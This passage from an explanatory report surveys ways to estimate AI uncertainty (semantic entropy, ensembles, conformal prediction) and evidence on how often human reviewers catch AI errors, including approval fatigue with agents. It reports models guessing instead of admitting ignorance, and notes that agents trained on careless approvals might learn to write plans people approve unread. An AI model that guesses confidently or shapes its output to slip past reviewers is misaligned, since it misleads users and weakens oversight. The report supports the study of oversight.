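3. The program computes each group's share of the samples, pₖ.
4. The semantic entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, summed over the groups. A higher number means more doubt.

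(This is the version for models that don't reveal token probabilities. The standard version uses those probabilities as well, and the two performed about equally well.)

For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the variant KRAS G12D instead of the correct one, KRAS G12C. Suppose the model answers G12C in seven of ten samples and G12D in the other three. Using natural logarithms, the entropy of the answers is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

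Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from wordings. Those models are now old, so the size of the gain may differ for current ones. The grouping can also be mistaken. In one case, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date and wrongly reported uncertainty.

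A paragraph may contain one invented fact among nine true ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split longer texts into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of the answers to those questions.

Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary. If a model learned a popular misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be zero, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover such cases. Repeated sampling would also have raised little or no doubt about the wrong verdicts that recurred in the hospital-record audits.

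### Disagreement in an ensemble

Comparing different models can expose an error that only one of them makes consistently. It can also separate two kinds of uncertainty that look the same in an average. Suppose two copies of a scan-reading network each put the chance of a tumour at 50%. The scan itself is probably unclear. If one copy gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the copies have learned different rules. Such disagreement is common in cases unlike the training data. A better scan might help in the first case, and more training data in the second.

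The method fails on errors that the members share, such as those on which all nine of Kohli's judges agreed. Deep ensembles also need a lot of computation, according to *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey of uncertainty methods by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026). Comparing the answers of two existing models takes much less, and Wang and Zhang cite evidence that even a weaker second model adds useful information.

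Letting ensemble members debate seems to add little. Wang and Zhang tested a method in which ten agents, all run on the same model, answer and then deliberate. It reached an AUROC of 0.79 on open-ended questions, about the same as simple agreement between five samples. A likely reason is that agents with a minority answer switch to the majority answer, even when it is wrong.

### Hybrids

Hybrid methods combine several of these signals. SteerConf repeats a question under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. It then multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how stable the confidence was and a measure of how often the most common answer appeared. DiNCo adjusts for the fact that a model may give high confidence to answers that can't all be true. If the model gives 90% to one answer and 80% to a contradictory answer, DiNCo divides 90 by 170 and gets 53%. It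 then averages that figure with the agreement between samples.

Combining signals helps when one detects errors that another misses, but sometimes there is no gain. Hobelsberger and colleagues multiplied token probability by sample agreement. Compared with token probability alone, this raised the AUROC by about 0.01 on two tasks, left it unchanged on trivia and lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79 on mathematics. No combination of these signals helps with a consistent false belief, because token probabilities and stated confidence are high and all the samples agree.

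### Comparisons of many methods

Wang and Zhang's June 2026 benchmark compares 24 methods that need only a model's output. They tested the methods on four models (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini), using 500 questions from each of four sets. Three sets were open-ended: trivia, questions that combine several facts, and conversational questions about a passage. The fourth was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods, averaged over the four models.

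| Method | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| SteerConf (hybrid) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, averaged over five samples | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DiNCo (hybrid) | 0.82 | not tested |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between chains of reasoning | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Arguments for every option, then probabilities | not tested | 0.86 |

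A different method discriminated best on each of the four sets. Hybrids did well in most settings, but a third hybrid, BSDetector, scored 0.78 on open-ended questions, no better than the good methods that use sample agreement alone. The method in the second row also combines stated confidence with repeated samples, although Wang and Zhang don't class it as a hybrid. It had the best average calibration on open-ended questions, with an error of 8.6 points, compared with 16.2 for SteerConf.

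GPT-5-mini answered 96% of the conversational questions correctly, but SteerConf's calibration error on them was 44 points, probably because the model followed the cautious prompts too closely. On multiple-choice questions, the best method had the model argue for each option in turn, then consider all the arguments before assigning probabilities. This method only works when there is a list of options. Comparing chains of reasoning did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because two sound arguments for the same answer can take quite different steps.

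Ou and colleagues reached a different ranking. They tested 21 methods on five models, using trivia, school mathematics and programming problems, and two measures of sample agreement, Deg and EigV, performed best overall. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, the same two scored about 0.78 on open-ended questions, behind the leaders. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks and mostly different methods, but a developer can't assume that the best method in either study will also be best on insurance claims. Ou and colleagues also found that larger models produced lower uncertainty estimates, so a threshold that suited one model may be wrong for the larger one that replaces it.

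### Ambiguous questions and questions with several answers

Nearly all of these tests use questions with one right answer, but users also ask vague questions and questions with many good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how such questions affect 16 methods, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, and another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking what the user meant.

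They measured each method by how well it chose which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. On the ambiguous questions, any definite answer counted as an error. These are averages over five models:

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (hybrid) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
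| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

All 16 methods did worse, on average, when the questions included either complication, and the methods that scored highest on clean questions dropped the most. No method scored above 0.43 on the full mixture.

The two complications push the scores in opposite directions. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows all of them, each gets a probability of about 1/N, and the uncertainty computed from token probability is log N. A model that knows four desert animals and names each a quarter of the time therefore gets the same score as a model that is guessing among four. This affected two of the smaller models less, perhaps because they knew only one of the valid answers and always gave it. When a question is ambiguous, the model tends to pick one reading and answer it consistently,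 so the score is high even though the system should ask what the user meant.

The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three of the five never did. This result probably makes them look worse than they are, because the prompt allowed only a one-sentence answer.

The researchers also tried five methods on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and found the same decline. Asking the model how confident it was held up best, scoring 0.54 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 for GPT-5.6 on the full mixture, while the best measure of sample agreement scored 0.39 and 0.28. This is some evidence that newer models can recognise a vague question when asked about their confidence. GPT-4.1, by contrast, fell from 0.86 on clean questions to 0.32 on the mixture.

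What a system should do when it is uncertain depends on the cause, which a single uncertainty score can't identify. If the system lacks a fact, it should look it up or abstain. If several answers are good, it can give any of them. If the question is unclear, it should ask for clarification.

### How often current models guess

A model can also abstain without an outside score by saying it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that at launch all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

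The firm now runs an updated version without the questions that had become too easy. It reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct. The rest are refusals and partly correct answers, so the rate roughly measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

In autumn 2026, leading models differ greatly in how often they guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest guessing rates, at 4% each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79% at its highest setting, but guesses on about 57% of the rest. That rate can be calculated from its net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The score implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, out of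 the 21% that were not correct.

A low rate doesn't by itself make a model more useful. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers. Over 1,000 questions, a model that knew half the answers and guessed on 4% of the rest would give 20 wrong answers, against about 120 for Fable, but it would leave up to 480 questions unanswered. A pharmacist might prefer such a model, but someone looking for ideas to check later would not.

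These habits depend partly on what developers reward. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing can only raise the score. The net score removes that incentive by subtracting wrong answers.

### Conformal prediction

None of the methods so far comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction does, and it can use almost any confidence score, even a poor one. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a model that sorts chest complaints into diagnoses:

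1. The developer sets aside calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, the developer computes a strangeness score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the tolerable miss rate. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, that is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
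4. For a new patient, the system returns every diagnosis whose strangeness score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of bronchitis and 10% of asthma, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. In a clear case, where the model gives pneumonia 97%, the set contains only pneumonia.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score among those of the 99 calibration patients. If all 100 patients come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be large and not much use. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, where coverage means how often the set contains the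 right diagnosis, not the share of cases that a system handles.

The argument needs the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also holds only on average, in several ways:

- The rate varies with the calibration cases. With 99 of them, the true rate for a particular system is typically within about 3 points of 90%.
- A group of patients can do much worse than the average. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of adults and 74% of children, and children are a fifth of the patients, the overall rate is exactly 90%.
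- The guarantee doesn't apply separately to small sets. Suppose half the patients get a single diagnosis and the other half get long lists that always include the right one. All the misses are then among the single diagnoses, and 20% of those are wrong. A clinic that accepts single diagnoses automatically and sends the rest to a doctor would have twice the error rate it expected.

Calibrating each group separately fixes the problem for groups that the developer knows about and has enough cases for. Without further assumptions about the data, a method can extend the guarantee to every individual patient only by returning sets too large to be useful.

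The argument about ranks no longer holds under distribution shift. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model assigns lower probabilities to the right diagnoses, more scores will land above 0.85 and the sets will miss more often than the stated rate, with no warning. Weighted conformal prediction, introduced in 2019, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If a new clinic has twice the share of elderly patients, each elderly patient in the calibration data counts roughly double. The method requires a good estimate of how the mix of cases has changed, and it assumes that the same symptoms still indicate the same diagnoses.

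Free text causes another difficulty because it has no fixed list of answers to choose from. Ou and colleagues list three methods that instead build the set from repeated samples of the model's answers. Such a set can't contain an answer the model never produced, so if the right answer appears among the samples for only 80% of questions, no threshold can make the set contain it for 90%.

Adaptive conformal inference, from 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeable data and adjusts its working miss rate after every case. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, it lowers the working rate by 0.9 points after each miss, which makes the next sets larger, and raises it by 0.1 points after each success. Nine successes cancel one miss, so in the long run the actual miss rate settles at 10% however the data change. The sets may still miss often for a while after a sudden change, and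 the method works only if someone soon learns the right answer to each case.

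## How many AI errors do human reviewers catch?

Sending a doubtful answer to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. Experiments with deliberate errors suggest that reviewers often miss them. Radiologists corrected between 20% and 46% of wrong AI suggestions, depending on their experience, and programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an AI agent's code. Reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones, so a person working with an AI system can be less accurate than the system alone.

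### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise the risk and respond to it, have the self-control to pay attention and act, and want to prevent the harm. The London reviewer who got distracted and filed a false diabetes diagnosis did not meet the third condition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational factors, including how much time reviewers are given and who is responsible for what.

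For someone who checks individual outputs, this comes down to five practical needs:

- Access to the evidence. A doctor who sees only an AI summary can't tell that the hospital's letter never mentioned diabetes.
- Skill. The reviewer has to know what a right answer looks like, or how to test for one.
- Time. Checking a summary against a ten-page letter takes much longer than reading the summary.
- Authority. A reviewer who notices an error but can't change the record can only watch it go through.
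- A reason to look. Most outputs are right, and wrong ones usually look just as plausible.

Reviewers can do a lot of checking and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect: it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. In one of these tasks, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't.

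Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%. Laziness explains few of the misses, because people did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Five people didn't realise what the evidence meant, and four others saw the defect but failed to fix it. The remaining 26 fixed it, and two more fixes came about in other ways.

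The participants usually didn't realize they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they missed. The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a rate measured on one kind of error may be very different from the rate on another kind.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each of the 40 cases came with an AI suggestion, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced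 readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The lower figures are catch rates, because readers could rate those cases correctly only by overruling the AI. The rate more than doubled with experience, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. Three in ten of the AI's suggestions were wrong, presumably far more than a hospital would accept from a real product, yet the readers still weren't suspicious enough.

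Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as human or AI. A second human opinion could therefore mislead a reviewer in much the same way.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who starts from the AI's estimate tends to adjust it only a little, even when they might have reached a very different answer on their own. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

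*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a study in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. By this measure, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good.

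The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all 560 assessments. The failure rate on wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not change how often harmful switches occurred, but it seems to have made the resulting estimates less accurate.

### When errors are rare

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

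The coding experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly attention fades after a visible failure. Each participant saw two such failures, in which the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second group included only six people, so the result is only suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

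If one success is enough to relax a reviewer, the hundreds in a row that a good AI system produces are unlikely to keep them alert. A high confidence score may relax reviewers further. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is sensible if confident answers are nearly always right, but the mistakes a model makes consistently also tend to come with high confidence, so they get the least attention.

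### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": automating routine work takes away the practice operators need to step in when the automation fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this now applies to AI agents, and that beginners who rely on them may never acquire the skill. They cite studies of weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who use automated systems heavily. They also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer catches.

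In the coding experiment, self-described beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If an advanced programmer's skills decayed to a beginner's level, the catch rate might fall by about two thirds. But these figures compare different people, including only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the experiment didn't measure whether or how fast reviewers' skills decay.

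### Better than the person, or better than both?

A company that adds an AI system to a human job can test whether the person does better with it than without it, or whether the two together do better than either alone. The second test is harder to pass, and it is the relevant one if the company is free to use the person, the AI or both. The first is enough when a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons.

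*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare results on different scales, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. A g of −0.23 means that the average pair scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below whichever of the two did better alone.

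| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

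On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 measurements came from such tasks. However, the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

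In two tasks from a single study, people who saw an AI's answer were more accurate than the AI only on the task where people were already better alone. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer with 69%. For pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The AI was wrong on 27% of the bird pictures and people who saw its answer were wrong on 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%.

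With the hotel reviews, people replaced more right answers than wrong ones. The catch rate doesn't include this kind of damage. If p is the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and s the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils, the residual error rate is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s.

Human review reduces errors only if pc is larger than (1 − p)s, where p is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and s is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. A reviewer who reduces errors now can therefore add them once the AI becomes more accurate. Take a reviewer who fixes half of the errors and spoils 1% of the right answers. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer fixes 50 and spoils 9, leaving 59 errors. If the AI gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 10, leaving about 15.

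People change right answers to wrong ones partly because they trust the AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it did about as well as those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although these were often based on information the radiologists had already seen. Moehring suggests that a somewhat weaker model may help more if it uses information that the person doesn't have.

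The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly predate current language models. As AI systems overtake people on more tasks, more human-AI pairs will presumably fall into the group that did worst, in which the AI alone outperformed the human alone. Newer evidence from medicine is limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Only two had results on diagnostic accuracy that could be pooled, and the combined result was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain. Clinical documents improved in quality, but factual error rates were still around 26% to 36%.

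### The case for feedback

Almost everyone in those experiments was new to the AI system they worked with. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers again and found that the typical study had a single session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had no way to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback on outcomes.

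In the August 2026 version of their reanalysis, human-AI pairs did better relative to the better partner in studies with feedback (g = +0.12) than in studies without it (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31). With both, the estimate was +0.30, but it rests on 24 measurements and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Perhaps explanations make any answer more persuasive, right or wrong, and people learn from feedback which explanations to believe.

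None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen such characteristics, and the direction of the result stayed the same each time. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their argument weakens the pessimistic reading of the meta-analysis, which mostly covered first encounters. It is less reassuring for jobs where nobody learns the right answer until months later, if ever.

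### What careful checking pays

Even skilled reviewers have to decide how carefully to check an AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argued in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that as AI improves, it becomes more expensive to motivate reviewers to check carefully.

Suppose a thorough check takes effort that a reviewer values at £1, and always finds any error. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each correct document. If the AI's draft was right, the reviewer gets the bonus even without checking. Checking matters only when the draft was wrong, which happens with probability p, so it raises the expected bonus by p times the bonus. That is worth the effort only if the bonus is more than £1/p. The employer must therefore offer more than £10 per correct document if one draft in ten is wrong, and more than £1,000 if one in a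 thousand is wrong.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved a general version. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. For more elaborate schemes that depend only on how many outputs are correct, such as random spot checks, the proof gives a minimum cost that grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p, but still has no upper limit.

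Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the drafts. If the employer puts a deliberate error into 5% of them and pays reviewers £25 for each one they correct, careful checking earns an average of £1.25 per document, however good the AI is. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors without checking the draft, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past.

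All of this assumes that reviewers weigh effort against money, and Yin and colleagues model that effort rather than measure it. But many doctors and engineers check carefully because they care about the result. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, and the evidence on rare errors makes this plausible. It adds that some firms may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

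That choice makes sense only in some cases. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 4% of cases remain wrong. With a better AI that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who has stopped looking, only 1% remain wrong. The second arrangement is safer on average, but the remaining errors are dangerous if they are severe and the organisation still relies on the reviewer to catch them.

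### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask for permission during a job, which may involve editing files, running commands and sending messages. The person who answers usually wants the job done, and each refusal delays it. At 20 seconds per request, 200 requests would take more than an hour. Mitchell and colleagues call the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue".

The requests are also hard to judge one at a time. Whether deleting a folder is safe, for example, depends on what the agent did ten steps earlier and what it plans to do next. The record of its actions and plans grows faster than anyone can read it, so developers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

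Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research and developers' own accounts, and report no approval or catch rates for agents' actions. Approval rates alone would be hard to interpret anyway. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfectly attentive person approves 99% and someone who never reads them approves 100%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission for future actions. *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to a measured catch rate, but its participants judged finished code rather than approving actions one by one.

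*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers thought supervising agents was demanding even when their workload had gone down. The study also hypothesized, but did not confirm, that developers look less closely as requests pile up. Better displays may help people find errors without necessarily making them more cautious. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with a new interface for following an agent's work, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right.

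Careless approval could also make later agents worse. If a developer trains a system on users' approvals, even a tired user's careless approval counts as a success. The system may then learn to produce short, confident plans that people approve without reading. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how such training works, but have not measured it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an AI takes during a long run. It recommends having a person decide at set points, chosen according to how risky and how reversible the next action is. Reviewers then have fewer requests and more time for each, but this helps only if dangerous actions still trigger a request.

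### Changes that may raise the catch rate

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer makes psychological sense, and some indirect evidence supports it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification before they saw an AI's. They switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are low, as they were among the tumour-cell experts, but neither result includes a comparable group that saw the AI's answer first. Judging first also takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users like systems less when the design discourages over-reliance on the AI.

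The evidence for feedback is somewhat better. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and their catch rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. About 92% did some extra checking in the first round and 91% in the second, but they recognised the defect more often, in 54% of cases compared with 31%. Their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may account for part of the gain, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Together with the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, this suggests that feedback is likely to help wherever the right answer becomes known soon enough to be useful.

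A proof supports planting errors, but no trial with real reviewers has yet measured whether it raises the catch rate on natural errors. Planted errors are also useful for measuring the catch rate. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 realistic planted errors, their employer can estimate that they catch roughly 40% of errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. Someone also has to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors do harm.

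The argument for limiting reviewers' workload rests mostly on common sense. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, but did not test these measures. In the coding experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. This suggests that careful review takes time, although people also needed time to fix the defects they caught.

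The simplest way to help reviewers correct more errors is to make correcting a suggestion as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. In many products, reviewers can accept a suggestion with one click but have to open a form and type the right answer to correct it.

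## Which cases should go to a person?

Reviewers can't check everything carefully, so most organisations have to choose which cases to send them. They usually choose the answers with the lowest AI confidence. This helps only if people do better than the AI on those cases, which are often just as hard for people. In two recent experiments, sending doubtful cases to unaided reviewers raised accuracy over the AI alone by 1.6 points in one and 0.4 points in the other.

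### Deferral by threshold

The simplest method sets a confidence threshold, as abstention does, and sends answers below it to a reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the idea to work from 1970. If every deferral counts as a fixed fraction c of an error, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. For example, if a deferral counts as a tenth of an error, the threshold is 90%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) instead derives the rule from experts' evaluations of the AI's answers, to automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among the answers that no expert checks.

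Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. It sends the 2,000 least confident answers to reviewers, and 600 of the errors are among them. The reviewers correct 70% of those errors, or 420. They also spoil 2% of the 1,400 right answers they see, or 28. The errors that remain are:

- 400 that the system never flagged
- 180 that it flagged but the reviewers missed
- 28 that the reviewers introduced

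That makes 608 errors in 10,000 cases, a residual error rate of 6.08%, down from 10%. In general, the rate is

p(1 − fc) + s(q − pf),

where p is the AI's error rate, f is the share of its errors that it flags, q is the share of all cases it sends to reviewers, c is now the catch rate, and s is the share of right answers that reviewers spoil. The table changes f and c in turn and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

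| Change | Errors flagged (f) | Catch rate (c) | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 6.08% |
| Cases chosen at random | 20% | 70% | 8.96% |
| Better flagging | 80% | 70% | 4.64% |
| Perfect flagging | 100% | 70% | 3.20% |
| Weaker reviewers | 60% | 40% | 7.88% |
| Better reviewers | 60% | 90% | 4.88% |
| Reviewers who miss nothing | 60% | 100% | 4.28% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the product fc, the share of all errors that the system flags and a reviewer then corrects. Flagging matters slightly more in this example, because ten more points of flagging lead to 70 more corrections, while ten more points of catch rate lead to 60. The order reverses with weaker reviewers. If they caught only 40% of the errors, about the same share as programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code, ten more points of flagging would add only 40 corrections, while ten more points of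 catch rate would still add 60. The same increase in points therefore adds more corrections when it goes to whichever of the two rates is lower.

The system could also flag more errors by sending more cases to reviewers. If they checked all 10,000, they would correct 700 errors and spoil 180 right answers, leaving an error rate of 4.8%. That is slightly worse than flagging 80% of the errors within the original 2,000 cases, and reviewing every case takes five times as much work. The real error rate would probably be even higher, because only 10% of the answers they checked would be wrong instead of 30%, and people tend to miss rare errors.

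### Predicting whether the person will do better

The example applies one catch rate to every flagged case, but a reviewer may be excellent at some cases and hopeless at others. A hospital that sends every diagnosis below 70% confidence to a doctor might have cases like these, with made-up figures:

| Case | AI's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Who decides under the 70% threshold | Who should decide |
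|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred X-ray | 55% | 50% | Doctor | AI |
| Sharp X-ray of an unusual condition | 60% | 90% | Doctor | Doctor |
| Sharp X-ray that the patient's history would explain | 85% | 95% | AI | Doctor |

The threshold gets two of the three cases wrong. The AI has low confidence on the blurred X-ray because the image contains too little information, and the doctor looks at the same image. In the last case, the doctor has an advantage that the AI's confidence can't reflect. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives an example of this kind, where the doctor may have the patient's medical records but the AI has only the X-ray.

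Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both chances. The system defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. Mozannar and Sontag's version adds one more option, "defer", to the list of answers a model can choose from. The model learns from past cases for which the developer has the right answer and the expert's own decision. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

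−log q(right answer) − e·log q(defer),

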